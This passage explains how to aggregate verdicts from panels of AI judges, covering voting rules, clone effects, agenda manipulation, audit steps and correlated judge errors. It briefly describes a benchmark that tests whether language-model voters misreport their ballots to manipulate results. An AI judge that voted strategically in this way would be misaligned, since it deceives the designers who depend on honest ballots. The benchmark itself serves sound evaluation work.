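The table shows the results of applying seven rules to the flood panel's rankings, with and without the slow levee (W). The only rule not yet described is Kemeny's, which finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the judges' pairwise preferences as possible and adopts the answer at the top.

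| Rule | Verdict with all four answers | Verdict without W | Always elects a Condorcet winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | X, Y and Z tie | X, Y and Z tie | No |
| Borda | Z | X, Y and Z tie | No |
| Copeland | Y and Z tie | X, Y and Z tie | Yes |
| Kemeny | Y | X, Y and Z tie | Yes |
| Schulze | X, Y and Z tie | X, Y and Z tie | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | X, Y or Z, depending on the tie-break | The same | Yes |
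| Maximal lottery | X, Y and Z, one third each | The same | Yes |

Borda and Kemeny each produce a single winner, Z under Borda and Y under Kemeny. The Borda scores are 6 points for Z, 5 for Y, 4 for X and 3 for W. The Kemeny ranking is Y, Z, W, X, which contradicts only one majority, the two judges who prefer X to Y.

Both verdicts depend on W, which no judge ranks first. Without it, X, Y and Z have 3 Borda points each. Adding W gives Z three more points, because all three judges rank Z above it, but gives Y only two and X only one. Here, listing a second version of any of the three plans makes that plan the Borda winner if every judge ranks the second version just below the first. If the list had included a second version of the buyouts instead of W, X would have won with 6 points.

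Schulze, maximal lotteries and ranked pairs with a suitable tie-break are independent of clones, so W does not affect their results. W does not affect plurality here either, but only because it is nobody's first choice. On this panel, though, the clone-independent rules do little to determine a winner. Five of the six majorities are two to one, so ranked pairs needs a tie-break to determine which of them to accept first. The tie-break that Berker and colleagues describe uses one judge's ranking, starting with the pairs that involve that judge's favourite. Y wins under Judge 1's ranking, Z under Judge 2's and X under Judge 3's. Using Judge 1's or Judge 3's ranking would elect that judge's own last choice, because the pairs accepted early include the one that the judge's favourite loses.

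Majorities vary more in size on larger panels, which helps ranked pairs and Schulze resolve cycles. In the nine-judge cycle where X beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2 and Z beats X by 5 to 4, both rules discard the narrowest majority and elect X. Borda ties X with Y at 10 points each.

Ranked pairs and Schulze are good choices for a designer who wants one verdict from a panel of this size and expects debaters to add copies of answers. A maximal lottery avoids favouring one part of a majority cycle over another, but it chooses at random, so the same ballots can produce different verdicts. Plurality is the easiest rule for judges because they name only their first choice, but it discards the most information about their preferences.

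Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) compared several of these rules in *Close and Sort*, using data from AI judges. They built 3,600 small elections in which the candidates were seven chatbots of similar ability and the "voters" were five questions, with one AI judge scoring all the replies. A majority cycle occurred in 34.7 per cent of these elections. They measured how far each rule's ranking fell short of the best one under a weighted form of Kemeny's rule, as a share of the total strength of the pairwise preferences. In elections with a cycle, the average shortfall was 7.1 per cent for Copeland, 9.7 per cent for Schulze and 9.9 per cent for a version of Borda.

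Those figures measure how closely each rule approximates Kemeny's, not which rule gives the best verdicts. The cycle rate doesn't describe panels of judges, and it counts cycles anywhere among the seven chatbots, including near the bottom of the ranking. But it suggests that cycles are common when AI judges cast few votes on closely matched answers.

*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles when comparing models on a financial language task. On the data it treats as clean, Borda, ranked pairs and the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a single score, all produced the same ranking. When rules disagree, the paper recommends checking for a faulty measure before concluding that the preferences conflict. For a panel, this means looking for a judge who always picks the first answer or whose replies the software has misread.

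### Why no rule is immune

Arrow's theorem explains why the designer can't find a rule free of these faults. Suppose a rule must turn any set of rankings of three or more answers into one group ranking. It must rank A above B if every judge does, and its ranking of A and B must depend only on how the judges rank those two. The theorem shows that the only rules meeting both conditions make one judge a dictator.

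On the flood panel, Borda fails the second condition, because adding W moves Z ahead of Y even though no judge has changed their mind about Y and Z. The majority relation meets both conditions, but it isn't a ranking because of the cycle.

According to Vannucci, Arrow defended the second condition mainly as a way to prevent agenda manipulation. Vannucci shows that how much of that condition a panel needs depends on when the judges cast their ballots. If they settle the list of answers first and then rank only the answers on it, protection from manipulation is closely tied to Arrow's condition. But the only rule that satisfies that condition along with some very weak requirements is one that declares all answers equal, whatever the judges think.

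If the judges instead rank every admissible answer at the same time as they propose which ones to list, many rules that treat all judges equally, including Kemeny's, resist manipulation. These rules may declare a tie when there is a cycle. The proof assumes, roughly, that judges want a group ranking close to their own.

To apply this idea, a panel can rank all the admissible answers once and keep that group ranking even if the chair later removes an answer. Removing W would then leave the order of X, Y and Z unchanged. Somebody must still decide which answers are admissible, and Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure has done so.

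The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any voting rule that always names one winner without using chance and allows at least three answers to win. Under such a rule, either one judge decides everything or some judge can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Under Borda, Judge 2, who prefers Y to Z, can gain by submitting Y, X, W, Z instead of their true ranking of X, Y, Z, W. Y then beats Z by 6 points to 5.

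*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this behaviour. For each test election, a program works out the result of every ballot the model could submit. The benchmark can therefore distinguish a model that votes honestly when lying would get it a better result from one that tries to manipulate the result and miscalculates. Four answers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an auditor can easily find out which judges could have gained by misreporting.

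### When the agenda cannot change the verdict

These theorems cover every possible set of rankings, but for a particular set the agenda setter may have no power. Anesi and Yu restate a classical result that, when foresighted judges vote on a fixed list, the outcome is independent of the agenda exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. This holds for the amendment procedure, the successive procedure and any other sequence of two-way votes. Sincere judges have less protection, since the successive procedure led them to choose a two-metre levee even though three metres was the Condorcet winner. The result also doesn't cover someone who adds an answer to the list.

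Anesi and Yu then prove that the same condition helps outside interests when a committee decides the same question repeatedly. Suppose the town chooses a flood policy every year, and each year's results change opinions only about the policy it tried. Without lobbying, the town would choose the buyouts in the first year and the levee in the next two. A construction lobby persuades the town to start with the levee.

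If there is always a Condorcet winner, the lobby can't lose by doing this. The buyouts were the Condorcet winner at the start, so they still beat every other policy the town hasn't tried. The town must therefore choose either the levee or the buyouts in the second year. If it chooses the levee, the lobby already has its two years of the levee. If it chooses the buyouts, it will have tried the same two policies as it would have without the lobby, so it will hold the same opinions and choose the levee in the third year.

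Forcing a policy through early can backfire when there is no Condorcet winner. In one of Anesi and Yu's examples, a committee left alone would adopt a group's favourite policy in every period after the first. If the group forces that policy through in the first period, the committee never chooses it again.

For a one-off verdict, only the result about agendas matters, because there are no later decisions to influence and a Condorcet winner doesn't make lobbying more attractive. Anesi and Yu note that without learning, a group has no reason to avoid improving its policy's chance of winning. Their model is more relevant to a panel that reviews the same policy every year. Even then, an AI judge will learn from earlier results only if the designer puts them in its prompt or retrains it. The theorem also requires a Condorcet winner under every set of opinions the committee might come to hold,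 and a single majority table can't establish that.

### Rules for a group of AI judges

The designer should state the voting rule instead of asking a model to produce a fair group decision. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested versions of GPT, Claude and Qwen on group recommendations. The models picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials in which the instructions specified a rule. When the rule was left open, choices varied between models, and in one experiment the share that fitted one of the two rules under study ranged from 27 to 61 per cent. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the outcome in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude. Ordinary software can count ballots without this variation, so there is no need to use a language model for it.

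Discussion among the judges can change the verdict as much as the counting rule does. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) had AI agents with different teaching roles propose, criticise and revise replies to students. Under every voting protocol, the winner changed in 56 to 70 per cent of cases, but the protocol affected how far votes shifted and which roles won. If a panel deliberates, the auditor therefore needs ballots from before and after the discussion.

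*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared consensus, voting and a single deciding judge using Llama 3 models. Consensus did best on knowledge questions, while voting and a deciding judge did better on logic. Results improved when each agent wrote its own solution before discussion, but got worse when discussions were longer. The models are old and all the tasks had correct answers, so we can't tell from these results which protocol suits a flood question. Still, the benefit of working independently at first is another reason to collect ballots before the judges confer.

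### An audit in six steps

1. Before the debate, publish who may propose answers, the deadline, the treatment of duplicates, the default, the voting rule, the tie-break and what will happen if there is a cycle.
2. After the debate, collect either a complete ranking from each judge or a verdict on every pair with the answers in both positions. Keep the individual ballots.
3. Compute the majority table. If no answer beats all the others, find the top cycle by starting with the answer that has the most wins, adding every answer that beats or ties with it, and repeating this for each answer added.
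4. Recount the ballots under every order of the amendment procedure and under several other rules.
5. Recount with a copy of each answer placed just below the original on every ballot, then with one of each pair of near-duplicates removed.
6. Compare the results with the official verdict.

Only the first two steps involve the judges. A computer can do the rest in moments, even though six answers have 360 distinct orders under the amendment procedure.

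On the flood panel, the third step starts with Z, then adds Y, X and W in turn, so all four answers are in the top cycle. The fourth step shows that each answer wins under some order, and the fifth shows that Borda's choice of Z depends on the slow levee. An auditor would conclude from these results that the panel prefers an immediate levee to a slow one and has no settled preference among X, Y and Z.

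If there is a Condorcet winner, the panel should normally adopt it, even if Borda or plurality picks a different answer. The auditor should also report the narrowest majority that result depends on. Suppose each of nine AI judges has a 10 per cent chance of switching sides when asked again, independently of the others. A 5–4 majority would then reverse on a second run about 29 per cent of the time, but a 7–2 majority only about 2 per cent. The designer should therefore use any spare budget to repeat the close comparisons, since one accidental reversal can create or hide a cycle.

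The recounts in the fifth step assume perfect clones and judges who don't change their minds when the list changes. The test for menu dependence checks the second assumption. If a judge fails the test, the panel needs new ballots with the copy on the list, because the old ones don't show how that judge would respond to it.

### What the audit costs

Six answers make 15 pairs. Showing each pair in both positions takes 30 presentations, so nine judges make 270 judgments.

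| Answers | Pairs | Presentations | Judgments, five judges | Judgments, nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 60 | 108 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 150 | 270 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 280 | 504 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 450 | 810 |

For AI judges, 270 calls is manageable unless each includes a long transcript. Running everything twice to measure random variation raises the total to 540. If each pair needs its own debate, the 15 debates will probably cost more than the judging. Asking each judge for a single ranking would reduce the 270 judgments to nine ballots, but it would hide any cycle in an AI judge's own preferences.

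The last four judges may add little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. The models tended to make the same mistakes. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 and five were worth 1.96. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. If they had erred independently, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

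Kohli also found that weighting votes by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's error rate, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A better voting rule therefore can't replace having judges who think differently. When a question has no correct answer, there are no errors to correlate, but a designer can still check how often two judges agree. If two nearly always agree, replacing one with a different kind of judge will help more than adding a tenth judge.

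### Biases that more votes cannot correct

Showing every pair in both positions reveals whether a judge favours whichever answer comes first. It does not reveal whether the judge favours answers with longer or more polished arguments. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons alone can never settle this. In the model they examine, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer *a*, shown first, to answer *b* are

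*θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *κ*.

Here *θ* is an answer's quality in the judge's eyes, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, *c* is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and *κ* is its preference for the first position. Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from *c* leaves every prediction unchanged. So if the levee's case is elaborate and the buyouts' case is terse, a win for the levee could reflect its merits or its presentation, and we couldn't tell which from any number of votes on those two texts.

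The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from AI judges, where changing the assumed bias never affected how well the model fitted the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software said to remove such a bias therefore relies on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. That assumption can make the results worse. On a set of news summaries where the longer ones tended to be better, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method identified from 52 to 43 per cent.

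The remedy is to give the judges a terse and an elaborate version of the same answer. The quality terms then cancel, so the comparison measures the bias directly. With six answers, this adds six pairs, or 108 judgments for nine judges. Xu, Zeng and colleagues also suggest checking the correction against a few comparisons with known correct results, but a flood panel has none. The bias was strong in cheap models and largely absent in the best ones they tested, though they tested some of those on only one or two sets of answers. A designer may find it simpler to have one writer prepare all the final cases at the same length.

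### Signs of a manipulated agenda

The completed audit may suggest that someone has shaped the result:

- The verdict loses to an answer it never met. The sign is stronger if every judge prefers that other answer.
- The chair changed the list, the order or the number of rounds after learning how the judges leaned.
- Removing an answer that nobody seriously supports changes the verdict.
- One person's favourites win more often than the possible orders would predict.

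None of these proves bad intent. The slow levee wins under only one of the 12 orders of the amendment procedure, so its victory deserves an explanation, but a chair who drew the order at random would produce it about 8 per cent of the time. A record of many decisions is much more informative. Suppose that, on each of ten questions, a chair's favourite would win in a quarter of the possible orders. If the chair chose the orders without regard to the result, the chance of the favourite winning seven or more times would be less than one in 250.

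Before seeing the results, the auditor must know what the chair wanted, because it is easy to find a pattern afterwards. A designer can avoid this inquiry by drawing the order at random in public. That removes the chair's influence over the order, but the order can still affect the verdict.

### When there is no stable winner

The panel should decide before the debate how it will handle a cycle. Otherwise, whoever chooses how to handle it afterwards will again control the agenda.

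If the panel advises someone else, it can report the cycle, the size of each majority and the answers it has ruled out. On the flood panel, the town council would learn that the judges reject the slow levee in favour of the immediate one, but that majority votes don't settle the choice among the remaining answers. The council could then decide openly which consideration matters most. In training, the developer can treat debates between members of the cycle as ties, so that debaters aren't rewarded just because the voting order favoured them.

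A panel that must return one answer can draw it from the maximal lottery. The panel should fix the ballots before the draw and allow only one draw, since a chair who could redraw could keep going until any answer with a nonzero probability came up. A random choice is easier to defend when the decision is small or reversible than when it means moving families out of their homes.

Keeping the default takes less work and is more predictable, but it favours whoever defined the default. It makes sense when the current policy is tolerable and changing it would be expensive, but not when every judge ranks the default below the same alternative, as with "spend nothing". The panel could require that the default belong to the top cycle and that the judges not unanimously prefer another answer to it.

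The panel can also invite new answers. A fifth flood plan that every judge ranked second, perhaps a lower levee with voluntary buyouts, would beat X, Y and Z by two votes to one and W by three to none. It would be a Condorcet winner even if no judge changed their ranking of the original four. A losing debater could also propose an answer that creates another cycle, so the panel should allow only one more round, keep all the old answers on the list, and collect complete new ballots under the rule it has already published.
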